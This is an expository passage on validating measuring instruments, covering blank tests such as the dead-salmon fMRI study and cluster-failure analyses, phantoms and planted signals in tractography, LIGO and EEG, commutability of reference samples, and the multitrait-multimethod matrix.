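The 2019 study of calibration sites tested six deserts for such trends by merging data from four satellite sensors with good records of stability. Two sites, Libya 4 and Egypt 1, showed no steady trend. Sudan 1 had darkened in five of the six bands of light, and the other three sites had changed in one or two bands each. The test is circular, because the deserts are themselves used to check satellites. Using four sensors reduces this problem, because they are unlikely to all drift in the same way. A site that is stable at one scale may also not be stable at another.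 Owda and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Comparative analysis of GOME and SCIAMACHY reflectance over Pseudo-Invariant Calibration Sites*, observe that the sites are small and that nobody had systematically examined them for instruments with larger pixels.

Desert sites can still reveal very slow drift. Vuppula, in *Normalization of Pseudo-invariant Calibration Sites for Increasing the Temporal Resolution*, combined several sites and found that Landsat 8's sensor drifted by no more than 0.15 per cent a year, which agreed well with measurements from the onboard devices. The method's uncertainty was within 3 per cent, but a trend over many readings can be much clearer than the level of any single reading.

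The Moon is steadier than any desert because it has no weather or farming, and its surface reflectance changes by less than one part in a hundred million per year. Its apparent brightness changes constantly with its phase and the slight wobble in the face it shows the Earth, so operators need a model to predict it for a given place and time. The US Geological Survey built one from more than eight years of telescope images. According to USGS's *Lunar Calibration*, the model predicts these variations to about 1 per cent, and a series of lunar readings can reveal a sensor's drift even more precisely. But the model's absolute brightness is uncertain by 5 to 10 per cent.

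A reference with such a large uncertainty can track small changes because a constant error cancels. Suppose a sensor reads 94 when the model predicts 100, and five years later reads 92 when the model again predicts 100. Whether the correct value is 95 or 105, the sensor has lost about 2 per cent of its sensitivity. The error matters when scientists need to know the actual amount of light, or need to join the records of two satellites when only one of them viewed the Moon.

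Several projects are trying to reduce the uncertainty in measurements of moonlight. *Measurements of Absolute, SI-traceable Lunar Irradiance* (Woodward, Turpie and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from a high-flying aircraft with an uncertainty of 1 per cent or less over much of the visible and near-infrared range. *Arcstone* (2026) describes a small satellite, launched in June 2025, that compares the Moon with the Sun through the same optics. The target uncertainty is below 0.5 per cent.

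The black sky around the Moon provides another check by serving as a blank test. *The Moon as a Climate-Quality Radiometric Calibration Reference* (2020) explains that this empty space shows what a sensor reads when it receives no light.

### The dead salmon

A famous blank measurement in neuroscience used a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the fish in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. According to a later article by Bennett and colleagues under the same title, they showed it 48 photographs in 12 ten-second blocks, each followed by 12 seconds of rest. They then analysed the scans as they would a human volunteer's, testing each *voxel* (a small block of the image) for a stronger signal during photographs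 than during rest.

A voxel counted as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests (p < 0.001) and if it belonged to a cluster of at least three such voxels. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 met both criteria, including a cluster in the brain cavity.

The expected number of false positives, before applying the rule about clusters, is easy to work out:

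8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9 per cent. Sixteen is twice the expected number, which is not very surprising. The researchers had smoothed the images, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and false positives came in clumps. They had also not corrected for the similarity between successive readings, which can make chance differences look more significant than they are. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* estimates that the same threshold would produce up to 100 false positives in a typical experiment on the whole human brain.

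The usual remedy is to correct for the number of tests. One kind of correction limits the chance of any false positive, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. When Bennett's team applied each of them, no voxels in the salmon passed, even with the limit relaxed from 5 to 25 per cent. Software for these corrections was widely available, but about a quarter of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected their results.

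The salmon result came from a bad threshold, not a fault in the scanner. But a dead fish is in some ways an easy blank, because it does not breathe, has no heartbeat and, the article reports, moved exceptionally little. An analysis could correctly show no response in the salmon and still misclassify a living person's pulse as a response to photographs.

### Tasks that never happened

In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson used a more realistic blank. They took brain scans of 499 healthy people resting in the scanner, invented task schedules, and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had been performing the tasks. They drew random groups of people and ran about three million group analyses with the three most popular software packages. The volunteers' brains were active, but that activity should not have followed an invented schedule. At the usual significance threshold,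 about 5 per cent of the analyses should have produced a false positive.

With some common settings, up to 70 per cent of the analyses produced false positives. The failures involved a method that corrects for multiple tests by looking at clusters. As *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, two neighbouring voxels are less likely to pass a threshold by chance than a single voxel, so a large cluster seems more convincing than scattered points. To set the minimum cluster size, the software needs an estimate of how far noise spreads from one voxel to the next. The packages assumed that the similarity between voxels faded quickly with distance, but in real brains it extended further, so noise alone produced large clusters. One package also had a bug that made the problem worse. The false-positive rate was much closer to 5 per cent when voxels had to pass p < 0.001 to join a cluster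 than when the threshold was p < 0.01. A method that shuffled the data instead of assuming a pattern for the noise mostly did well.

The original article stated that the results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature. The authors later corrected this to "a number of" studies. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the cluster method with the lenient threshold. Even those were not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would still appear in a better analysis. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 studies had made no correction for multiple tests at all, the mistake the salmon had illustrated.

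Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who had helped to develop one of the packages, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster method fails only with a low threshold. Theory predicts this failure, they argued, because its approximations don't hold at low thresholds. Their reply explains the finding more than it rebuts it, since many researchers had been using low thresholds. In a commentary on the 2016 article *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample their images, which the article had not discussed.

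Other critics questioned the blank. If every volunteer gets the same invented schedule, anything that tends to happen at the same moment in every scan could line up with it and look like a response. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, addressed this by trying designs with several kinds of event and different random schedules for different people, and they stood by their main conclusions.

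### Choosing a blank and a positive control

A good blank matches the real case in everything except what the instrument is meant to detect. For a home pregnancy test, urine from someone who is not pregnant is a better blank than tap water, because something in urine other than the pregnancy hormone might turn the strip blue. For fMRI, an empty scanner would reveal electronic noise. A dead salmon adds the effects of tissue, and a resting person also adds those of breathing, a pulse and small movements. Researchers who study AI systems can use networks with random weights as blanks for their tools.

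The right blank depends on the claim being tested. A resting volunteer is a suitable blank for a response to photographs but a bad one for a daydreaming detector. People daydream in scanners, so a positive result might well be correct.

Clean results on a few blanks are also weak evidence that an instrument rarely gives false alarms. An instrument with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent has a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of giving none in twenty independent blanks. Eklund's team could measure the error rate because it had thousands of blank analyses for each setting.

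Even endless blanks leave a large gap. Multiplying the true value in the earlier equation for a reading by the instrument's sensitivity, a, gives

x = aT + b + e

An ideal instrument has an a of 1. On a blank, the true value T is zero, so the average reading measures the systematic error b but not a. A scale that reads zero when empty may still read 5 per cent too high with a loaf on it. An instrument with an a of zero detects nothing but still passes every blank, just as a smoke alarm with no battery stays silent when there is no smoke.

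This is why a blank needs a *positive control* beside it, a case in which the thing sought is present and the instrument should respond. Joseph Weber's critics used one when they fed pulses into their gravitational-wave detectors, which had found no signal. In the reliability study, the strong group activations served as a positive control by showing that the tasks and the analysis worked. Researchers also need both tests to choose a threshold. A strict enough threshold will remove false brain activity from a scan of a dead salmon, but one that is too strict will also remove real activity from scans of living people. The best positive controls, such as the test objects called phantoms, have known contents, so they show how much of the signal the instrument recovers as well as whether it responds.

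## Testing on objects with known contents and on planted signals

A *phantom* is a test object whose contents are known because someone built it. If a baker hides twelve raisins in a loaf, and a scanner detects ten of them plus three that aren't there, the baker can count two misses and three false detections without a better scanner, because the loaf's contents are already known. Where building a whole object is impractical, researchers can add a known signal, called a *planted signal*, to the real system and check whether the instrument detects it.

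In most of these tests, researchers choose the contents, ideally including some that are hard to detect and leaving some areas empty. They hide the contents from the analysts, who might otherwise adjust their settings until they got the expected answer. The analysts measure and commit to an answer before anyone compares it with the actual contents.

Misses and false finds need separate scores. The raisin scanner found 10 of 12 raisins (83 per cent), and 10 of its 13 finds were real (77 per cent). A more sensitive setting might find all 12 raisins but report 30 finds in total. A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off, because most of a loaf is not raisin, and a scanner that never reported any raisins would still be right about almost all of the loaf.

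The last step is to ask how far the result carries over to the real thing. Quantitative MRI measures physical properties of tissue instead of just producing a picture. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed its standard phantom with the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM). The phantom is a water-filled sphere about 20 centimetres across that holds smaller spheres of salt solution. Some have known relaxation times, which describe how quickly the magnetisation recovers and how quickly the signal fades, and others sit at known positions to reveal distortion. NIST measures the solutions separately, so a hospital can trace its readings to a national standard. But each small sphere holds one uniform liquid, while a single voxel of brain may mix several kinds of tissue, so a scanner that measures the phantom accurately can still be inaccurate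 for brain tissue.

### Phantoms for brain wiring

Diffusion MRI tractography infers the brain's wiring from the movement of water, which travels more easily along nerve fibres than across them. A program estimates the direction of the fibres in each voxel, then traces a line, called a streamline, by taking small steps in those directions from a starting point. A group of similar streamlines is called a bundle and should correspond to a real pathway between two regions. This inference is difficult because a voxel two millimetres wide contains a great many fibres, which may cross, merge or fan out.

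The Fiber Cup was an early physical test object. *Diffusion Capillary Phantom vs. Human Data* describes it as seven bundles of acrylic fibres, each 20 micrometres thick, laid out like a slice through a human brain. In a 2009 contest, researchers used ten tractography methods on scans of the object to trace one path through each of 16 chosen points. The judges scored how far each path strayed from the true one in position, direction and curvature. On noisier scans, methods that assumed smooth fibres or a smooth signal tended to do better.

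Every chosen point lay on a real bundle and each method had to return one path for it, so the contest could show when a method followed a wrong path but not how many false connections it would produce without these constraints. *A Symmetry-Based Method to Infer Structural Brain Networks from Probabilistic Tractography Data* notes that the phantom also had no complex three-dimensional structures. *D-BRAIN* reports the criticism that water in the phantom moved too evenly in all directions, which favoured certain methods.

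The ISMRM 2015 Tractography Challenge used a simulated brain instead. As Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) describe in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, a radiologist picked out 25 major bundles from a volunteer's scan, and software simulated the images a scanner would produce from a brain containing exactly those bundles. The simulation included noise, distortion and head movement. Twenty research groups from 12 countries submitted 96 reconstructions.

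| Score | Average over the 96 submissions |
|---|---|
| True bundles found, out of 25 | 21 |
| False bundles produced | 88 |
| Streamlines that belonged to a true bundle | 54% |
| Share of a true bundle's volume recovered | 36% |
| Extra volume, relative to the true bundle | 29% |

No submission found all 25 bundles, and ten found 24. Each of the 69 submissions that found at least 23 true bundles also included at least 37 false ones. The teams often made the same mistakes, and 41 of the 64 bundles that appeared in most submissions did not exist.

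Better scans would not have solved the problem. The organisers gave two tracking programs the true fibre directions, with no noise and at resolutions as fine as half a millimetre. The results still contained 102 false bundles on average and never fewer than 73. The reason is that bundles squeeze through shared bottlenecks, where they run almost parallel. If two bundles pass through one, a program that knows only the local directions may connect any of the four ends to any other. That makes six possible connections, of which two are real and four false. For n bundles the number of possible false connections is

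n(2n − 1) − n = 2n(n − 1)

In the left temporal lobe of the phantom, six bundles run through one bottleneck, which allows up to 60 false connections.

Some of the false bundles looked like pathways that anatomists have described in real brains, such as the arcuate fasciculus, which is associated with language. The phantom did not contain it, but more than 80 per cent of submissions did, because programs had joined pieces of two other bundles. Real brains may well have an arcuate fasciculus, but tractography would probably report one either way, so evidence for it has to come from other methods.

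The organisers had used tractography to build the phantom, and Maier-Hein and colleagues accept that this may have favoured methods similar to their own. This possible bias matters for ranking the teams but does little to undermine the main finding, because pathways that tractography had already traced should, if anything, have been easy for it to trace again.

### Errors in the answer key, and methods that learn it

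The challenge's scoring was also faulty. Renauld, Théberge and colleagues (2023), in *Validate your white matter tractography algorithms*, fed the true bundles into the scoring software, which should have given them a perfect score. They scored 95 per cent overlap and 9 per cent extra volume. Some true bundles contained broken or looping lines, and the software sometimes assigned a streamline to the wrong bundle. It had credited only 2 submissions with finding the posterior commissure, a tiny bundle linking the two halves of the brain, while a corrected system credited 25.

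The main conclusions still held, since teams found most bundles but only about half of their streamlines were valid. The team scoring the results stopped counting false bundles because the count depends heavily on how software groups stray streamlines. The average of 88 false bundles is therefore a rough figure, and the share of invalid streamlines is better evidence of the same problem.

Later methods have scored much higher. A common summary is the *Dice score*, which combines the share of the true volume recovered (R) with the extra volume (E):

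Dice = 2R / (1 + R + E)

The Dice score is 100 per cent only if R is 1 and E is zero. Under the corrected scoring, the best submission from 2015 averaged 58 per cent, and a newer processing pipeline reached 64 per cent. In *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography* (Renauld, Poulin and colleagues, 2026), a neural network reached 91 per cent, and 96.5 per cent of its streamlines were valid.

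The network's makers had trained it on the phantom's own true bundles and had also used the true anatomy to decide where streamlines could start and run. When they removed one bundle at a time from the training data, the score for the anterior commissure fell from 86 per cent to zero, and that for the corpus callosum, the largest bundle in the phantom, fell from 86 to 4. When they trained the network on streamlines from ordinary tractography instead, its overall Dice score was 69 per cent. The researchers say the high scores show that the network was reproducing the phantom's anatomy, not that it could generalise. On real brains, its results looked noisier, with stray streamlines in the brainstem.

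Such a network could be useful for quickly tracing well-known pathways, but a surgeon whose patient has unusual wiring should not rely on it. Holding back a random share of the known streamlines does little to help. *TractoTransformer* (Waizman, Benou and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 80 per cent of a phantom's streamlines and tested it on the same phantom, but streamlines within a bundle are so alike that the rest nearly duplicated the training data. *DDTracking* (2025) avoided this by training only on real brains and then testing on the phantom. It is safer to tune a method on one case and score it on another. Teams did this with different tracer injections in monkey brains in a challenge described in *Mesoscale Brain Mapping*.

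### Secret signals in a gravitational-wave detector

A planted signal passes through the real system, including its noise and quirks, so less has to be simulated. Joseph Weber's critics planted signals openly by feeding pulses into their detectors. LIGO, the American observatory that later detected gravitational waves, planted them secretly to test its scientists as well as its equipment.

LIGO's detectors compare distances along arms four kilometres long by bouncing laser light between mirrors. On 16 September 2010, a few authorised people moved the mirrors slightly to imitate a gravitational wave from the merger of two collapsed stars. The other scientists knew that such a test was possible but not whether or when it would happen. Their software flagged the event within minutes, and they estimated that noise would produce an event that strong less than once in 7,000 years. They spent months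 checking it and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, at a meeting in California, the organisers revealed that the signal had been planted.

The secrecy mattered because a detection depends on people as well as equipment, and scientists who know that a signal is false may skip the arguments about whether the evidence is good enough. After a similar test in 2007, the collaboration had decided that the evidence was not good enough. One or two secret signals cannot show how often the system misses real ones, so LIGO's scientists also add large numbers of simulated signals to their recordings. Neither method tests whether the theory used to calculate the signals is right. Because signals were sometimes planted in secret, when a real wave arrived in September 2015 the scientists first had to make sure that nobody had planted it.

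### Known targets on the ground

Satellite operators can plant targets on the Earth's surface. For radar satellites, they set out corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles that send a radar beam back the way it came. The size of the plates determines how bright the reflector should appear, and a survey fixes its position, so operators can check both brightness and location with one object. For satellites that measure sunlight, operators put instruments around a patch of ground to record its reflectance and the state of the air as the satellite passes. They then use a model of the atmosphere to calculate how much light should reach the satellite, so an error in the model would look like an error in the satellite.

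In 2021 a team led from Stanford University tested methane detection in a way closer to the LIGO exercise, releasing metered amounts of gas in the Arizona desert while satellites passed overhead. Five groups analysed the images without knowing how much gas had been flowing. They detected 71 per cent of the releases, and three-quarters of their estimates were within 50 per cent of the metered amount. A bright, even desert is one of the easiest backgrounds for seeing methane, so the same satellites would probably do worse over farmland or sea.

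### Electric pulses at known points in the brain

EEG records voltages on the scalp. *Source localisation* estimates from them where in the brain they arose, which can help surgeons find the origin of a patient's seizures. The problem has no unique solution, because there are far more possible sources than electrodes. *Virtual iEEG from Scalp EEG* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some activity would change the voltage at an electrode inside the brain without changing any scalp reading. Each method therefore adds assumptions, such as a preference for weak or smooth sources.

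Doctors planning epilepsy surgery sometimes implant electrodes in a patient's brain. A brief pulse between two neighbouring contacts creates a source whose position is known from scans. Researchers can then test how accurately a method locates that source from the scalp recording alone.

Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods*, stimulated known locations inside the brains of seven patients wearing 256-electrode EEG caps, then tried to find those locations from the EEG. For each of the 61 sessions, the researchers tried 4,800 combinations of method, settings and number of electrodes. The best combination missed the true location by 5.4 mm on average, but they used the true location to pick it, which a surgeon cannot do. Across all combinations, errors generally ranged from about 2 to 50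 mm.

In *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation* (2023), Unnwongse, Rampp and colleagues used 37 scalp electrodes and found average errors in locating the source of 10.3 to 26 mm, depending on its depth and how well they assumed the skull conducts electricity. With the usual assumption for adults, the average error was 14.4 mm for sources within a centimetre of the skull and 23.4 mm for those more than four centimetres deep. They judge that an error of two or three centimetres might not matter if surgeons are removing a whole lobe, but would matter for a small operation.

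In both studies the scalp electrodes recorded the pulse itself, not the brain's response to it. A pulse is short and confined to one spot, and researchers can average recordings of a hundred repetitions, whereas a seizure may involve a wide area and happen once. Unnwongse and colleagues cite two studies of real seizures in which the estimated locations were typically 30 to 47 mm from where implanted electrodes detected the onset. Those electrodes may have missed the true onset, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

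Suzuki, Wada and Sugiura (2026), in *CANDLE*, instead tested methods on the brain's responses to stimulation in 32 patients. These responses are real brain activity, whereas researchers who use the pulse have to argue that it resembles brain activity. But the pulse's source is known exactly, while the source of a response is less certain because activity spreads from the stimulated point to other regions.

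Surgery provides another partial check. *High-Density EEG Source Localisation of averaged interictal epileptic Discharges* covers 44 patients, of whom 30 did well after an operation, which suggests that the surgeons removed the right tissue. In 67 per cent of those 30, the estimated source was within 10 mm of the removed area. This check uses real epileptic activity, but the removed area can be several centimetres wide, so an estimate close to it can still be some way from the source.

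### Moving a construct by experiment

Psychologists can sometimes test a measure of fear by making people more afraid, even though they can't produce a known amount of fear in anyone. Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt (2025), in *Calibration experiments*, propose testing measures this way. Researchers choose a manipulation that the field already accepts, write down the score that each condition should produce, run the experiment, and correlate the measured scores with the predicted ones. Bach and colleagues call this correlation *retrodictive validity*.

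One example is a 2023 experiment on fear learning by Xia and colleagues. Volunteers repeatedly saw two cues, only one of which was paired with something unpleasant. Learning theory predicts a stronger association for that cue, so the researchers gave it a predicted score of 1 and the other a score of 0. They then compared how well five bodily measures correlated with these scores. Three had correlations close to zero, which suggests that they did not measure the learning at all. The correlation was 0.46 for the strength of the startle reflex and 0.60 for the widening of the pupil.

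The method can rank measures without anyone knowing the true scores. If s is the predicted score, t the true one and y the measured one, then

y − s = (t − s) + (y − t)

The first bracket is the amount by which the manipulation failed to have its intended effect, and it is the same for every measure taken in the same experiment. If the two brackets are unrelated, any difference in how well two measures follow the predictions must therefore come from the second bracket, the measurement error. The figure of 0.60 reflects both kinds of failure, so it does not measure the accuracy of pupil size alone.

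Bach and colleagues also simulated two questionnaire scales for confidence, one of which distorted high and low values more than the other did. The scales correlated at 0.88, and the worse one was slightly more reliable, so comparing the scales or repeating the measurements would not have exposed the distortion. But the worse scale's retrodictive validity was 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the better one. Because the researchers built the distortion into the simulation, the result shows that the method can find such a fault but not that real scales have it.

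The approach does not work for stable traits such as adult intelligence, which nobody knows how to raise or lower on demand. Any flaw in the manipulation also weakens the test. A cue that predicts something unpleasant may make people more alert as well as more afraid, and pupils widen when people are alert, so pupil size might do well in the test because it tracks alertness rather than fear. Bach and colleagues suggest running a second experiment that changes only the suspected confound, in this case alertness. A good measure of fear should stay roughly the same.

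### Commutability

Every test in this section uses a stand-in, so Collins's objection to calibrating Weber's detectors applies to all of them. The instrument may respond differently to the stand-in than to the real thing. Laboratory medicine calls the property that a good stand-in needs *commutability* and has a way to test for it.

Laboratories check their blood tests on reference samples, which manufacturers often freeze-dry, stabilise or add substances to so that they keep for months. This processing can change how a sample behaves in a test. For example, freeze-drying can damage the particles that carry fat in the blood and make the sample cloudy. The cloudiness would disturb a test that shines light through the sample but might not affect one that works differently.

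To test commutability, a laboratory measures a few dozen patients' samples with two methods and works out how the results usually relate. It then measures the reference sample with both. Suppose method B usually reads between 1 per cent lower and 5 per cent higher than method A on patients' blood, but on the reference sample A reads 100 and B reads 112. The reference sample is not commutable for these two methods, because the 12 per cent gap is well outside the usual range for patients' blood.

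Ignoring this can make a good test worse. Suppose A is correct and the laboratory divides all of B's readings by 1.12 so that B agrees with A on the reference sample. A patient whose true value is 100 used to get a reading of 102 from B and now gets 91. The error has grown from 2 per cent to 9 per cent, even though the laboratory's records show perfect agreement with the reference.

The test does not require the true value of any patient's sample, which makes it attractive to other fields. But if patients' results scatter widely, almost any reference sample will fall within their range, so laboratories need to decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept. The reference sample will also wrongly appear commutable if processing disturbs both methods in the same way.

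Commutability is the main limit of every phantom, because a test on known contents shows only how an instrument performs on the phantom. *Diffusion Capillary Phantom vs. Human Data* compared methods on the Fiber Cup and on human scans, and found different results on the two. The mismatch can also make instruments look worse than they are. The 2023 rescoring of the ISMRM challenge found that the simulated anatomical scan supplied to teams was too unrealistic for standard programs that outline brain tissue, so some teams may have lost points at a step that would have worked on a living person.

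### Easy phantoms and missing contents

Simulated data are often easier to analyse than real data because the people who make them leave out whatever they find hard to model. Tests of EEG source localisation commonly simulate a few isolated currents in an otherwise quiet brain. *Minimizing the distortions in electrophysiological source imaging of cortical oscillatory activity* instead based its simulated currents on recordings of the brain's magnetic field, and concluded that errors on real data might be much more severe than the usual tests suggest. A method that finds every strong signal may still miss weak ones, so one remedy is to plant signals of many strengths, including some too weak for anyone to find, and report how the detection rate falls as the signals weaken.

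Contents that nobody thought to include are harder to guard against. The ISMRM phantom's 25 bundles filled 71 per cent of the white matter and included none of the short fibres that link neighbouring folds of the brain. Maier-Hein and colleagues expect that adding more bundles would produce even more false ones.

Many blood tests use biotin, a vitamin, to attach the molecules they are measuring to a surface. If a patient takes large doses of biotin, the excess in the blood interferes with this step, and some tests then read far too low. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors about this after a patient taking high doses died following falsely low results on a test for heart damage. Reference samples with normal amounts of biotin would not have revealed the fault. Laboratories can now add biotin to samples to check for interference, but only because they know to suspect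 it. A heart test that did not rely on biotin would have given a different result from the faulty one on that patient's blood, even if nobody had known why.

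## Comparing unlike methods that should and should not agree

Scientists can check an instrument against one that works on a different principle, even without an object of known value. A baker who distrusts a spring scale can weigh the same loaf on a balance, which has no spring to wear out. If the two agree, the baker has *convergent evidence*, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing.

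Measures can also agree when they should not. If scores on an anxiety questionnaire match scores on a boredom questionnaire as well as they match other measures of anxiety, the anxiety questionnaire may be measuring a general readiness to complain. *Discriminant evidence* is a lack of agreement between measures of different things. Psychologists have a standard way to collect it at the same time as evidence that measures of the same thing agree.

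### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. Answers to a questionnaire about patience depend partly on how patient people are and partly on how they answer questionnaires, since some people agree with almost any statement and others flatter themselves. A researcher who measures only one trait by one method can't separate these influences, so Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating every measure with every other.

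Suppose researchers measure patience and generosity in a large group of adults, using a questionnaire and a friend's ratings, and get these correlations:

| | Patience, questionnaire | Generosity, questionnaire | Patience, friend | Generosity, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Generosity, questionnaire | 0.55 | (0.80) | | |
| Patience, friend | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
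| Generosity, friend | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The same trait measured by different methods correlates at 0.30, different traits measured by the same method at 0.55, and different traits measured by different methods at 0.10.

For Campbell and Fiske, the 0.30 has to be clearly above zero, which is the convergent evidence. It should also be higher than 0.10, since two measures that share a trait ought to agree better than two that share nothing. These measures pass both tests. But 0.30 should ideally be higher than 0.55 as well, and here they fail. Knowing how patient people call themselves is a better guide to how generous they call themselves than to how patient their friends think they are. (With three or more traits there is a further check, that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods one uses.)

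A simple model puts sizes on the trait and the method. Assume that their effects add up and are unrelated, and let g be the share of variance common to all four measures, t the share that belongs to a trait and m the share that belongs to a method. Then

g = 0.10

g + t = 0.30, so t = 0.20

g + m = 0.55, so m = 0.45

The method accounts for 45 per cent of the variance in scores, the trait for 20 per cent, random error for 20 per cent, and the particular combination of trait and method for 5 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent is g. Even if all of g reflected the traits, because patient people really are more generous, the traits would account for only 30 per cent.

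A general factor is often hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that asked some questions in words and others in pictures. One analysis attributed 61 per cent of the systematic variance to a general factor, just over 21 per cent to the form of the question and less than 12 per cent to whether the question was mechanical or electrical. The general factor might reflect workshop experience, which the test was supposed to detect, or familiarity with multiple-choice exams, because both forms used multiple choice. Only a method without multiple choice could separate these two explanations.

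When Campbell and Fiske reviewed published data, they found that the method of measurement usually affected scores more than the trait being measured did. They had not deliberately chosen bad examples, and they thought most psychologists would have expected better results.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers every correlation in the matrix, so part of the gap between 0.30 and a perfect 1 is noise. Reversing the earlier formula for this effect gives an estimate of what the correlation would be without it:

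corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

With both reliabilities at 0.80, the 0.30 becomes 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. The correction also raises the other correlations, from 0.55 to 0.69 and from 0.10 to 0.125, so method still has a larger effect than trait. The correction matters more when reliabilities differ, because a noisy measure of the right trait can look worse than a precise measure of the wrong one. Marsh et al. (2026) extend Campbell and Fiske's framework with latent correlations, which are estimated with a statistical model that accounts for measurement error.

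The correction removes only random error. Consistent self-flattery counts towards reliability, so it still affects the corrected figure of 0.375. The formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. If people answer both in one sitting, a bad mood may lower both scores, which raises the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies that increase.

Low reliabilities make the corrected correlation very unstable. If two measures with reliabilities of 0.30 correlate at 0.35 in a small sample, the corrected correlation is 1.17, which is impossible. Even a sound correction describes perfectly reliable instruments, which nobody has. A clinic that uses the questionnaire gets the observed agreement of 0.30, not the corrected 0.375.

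### Measures that share little but a name

Campbell and Fiske reproduce part of a real matrix from a 1957 study by Burwen and Campbell. The study used an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits to measure 57 people's attitudes towards their fathers, bosses and peers. Burwen and Campbell wanted to know whether people have a general attitude to authority that covers both fathers and bosses.

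In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64. Alone, this would have seemed to support the theory. But attitudes to father and peer correlated at 0.65, and attitudes to boss and peer at 0.76, although peers have no authority. When attitude to father was measured by one method and attitude to boss by the other, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.19. The interview scores apparently reflected something about how each person came across in an interview.

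The two measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10, and those of attitude to peers at 0.23. Attitude to the father had the highest correlation between methods, at 0.40, which also exceeded its correlation with anything else measured by the other method. Correcting that figure for unreliability would be unwise, because the checklist's reliability for fathers was only 0.24 and the researchers gave none for the interview. If the interview's reliability was below about 0.67, the corrected correlation would exceed 1. With 57 people, the observed 0.40 is itself uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way.

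In 2011 Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern combined 282 samples, with 33,564 participants, to compare measures of self-control. Self-report questionnaires correlated with one another at about 0.50. Laboratory tasks of executive function, such as the Stroop task, correlated with one another at about 0.15 and with the questionnaires at about 0.10.

Noise explains some of this. Scores on many of these tasks are differences between two reaction times, and subtraction lowers reliability, as it does in brain scans. But if the tasks had a reliability of 0.40 and the questionnaires 0.80, correcting for unreliability would raise a correlation of 0.10 only to 0.18. The tasks and questionnaires may also measure different things. A questionnaire asks how people usually behave when tempted, whereas a task records their best effort for a few minutes with no temptation present. Or self-control may be a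 loose name for several largely unrelated abilities, which would explain why the tasks barely agree among themselves. Duckworth and Kern nevertheless judged the construct coherent, because the average correlation across all types of measure was 0.27, and recommended using several methods together. But that average obscures how weakly the tasks correlate with one another and with questionnaires, so it should not reassure someone who plans to use only one task.

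When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske allow that both may be inadequate, that one may be measuring something else, or that the trait may not be a single thing. The correlation alone does not show which explanation is right. Schimmack makes the same point about moderate agreement. A correlation of 0.4 between people's ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them could mean that the self-ratings are very good and the friends' ratings mediocre, or the reverse. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the observed correlation is the product of each measure's correlation with the trait, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4 whichever measure has the 0.8. A third measure, unlike the other two, can settle which is better, but only under assumptions that also need to be justified.

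When two measures agree poorly, researchers can make the noisier one longer and see whether the agreement improves. If it doesn't, noise was not the main problem. They can also look at what else each measure correlates with, since a supposed test of patience that closely follows reading speed is probably a test of reading.

### Choosing the methods and the traits

Two methods can be more or less alike. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between the most similar methods (reliability) to agreement between the most different (validity). Agreement between two halves of one questionnaire is near the reliability end. They recommend varying who observes, what the observer sees and how the scoring works, so that there is no prior reason to expect the methods to share an error.

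Lower agreement can be better evidence when the ratings are more independent. In one of their examples, 124 clinical psychology students rated themselves and teammates they had lived with for six days, and staff also rated the students. For assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated with the teammates' at 0.71, while the teammates' correlated with the students' own at 0.46. The 0.71 is weaker evidence than it looks because the staff had seen the other ratings before making theirs, whereas the students and their teammates could not see one another's.

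The traits that should not agree need to be chosen just as carefully. Showing that a measure of social poise is unrelated to an interest in art is easy and proves little. Campbell and Fiske would also want to see the measure distinguished from leadership, which someone could plausibly confuse with social poise. In the student ratings, self-rated assertiveness correlated at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness, slightly higher than with their ratings of assertiveness. A comparison with artistic interests would not have revealed this overlap. No set of comparisons is complete, because a measure that differs from every trait in the matrix may still be measuring one that nobody included.

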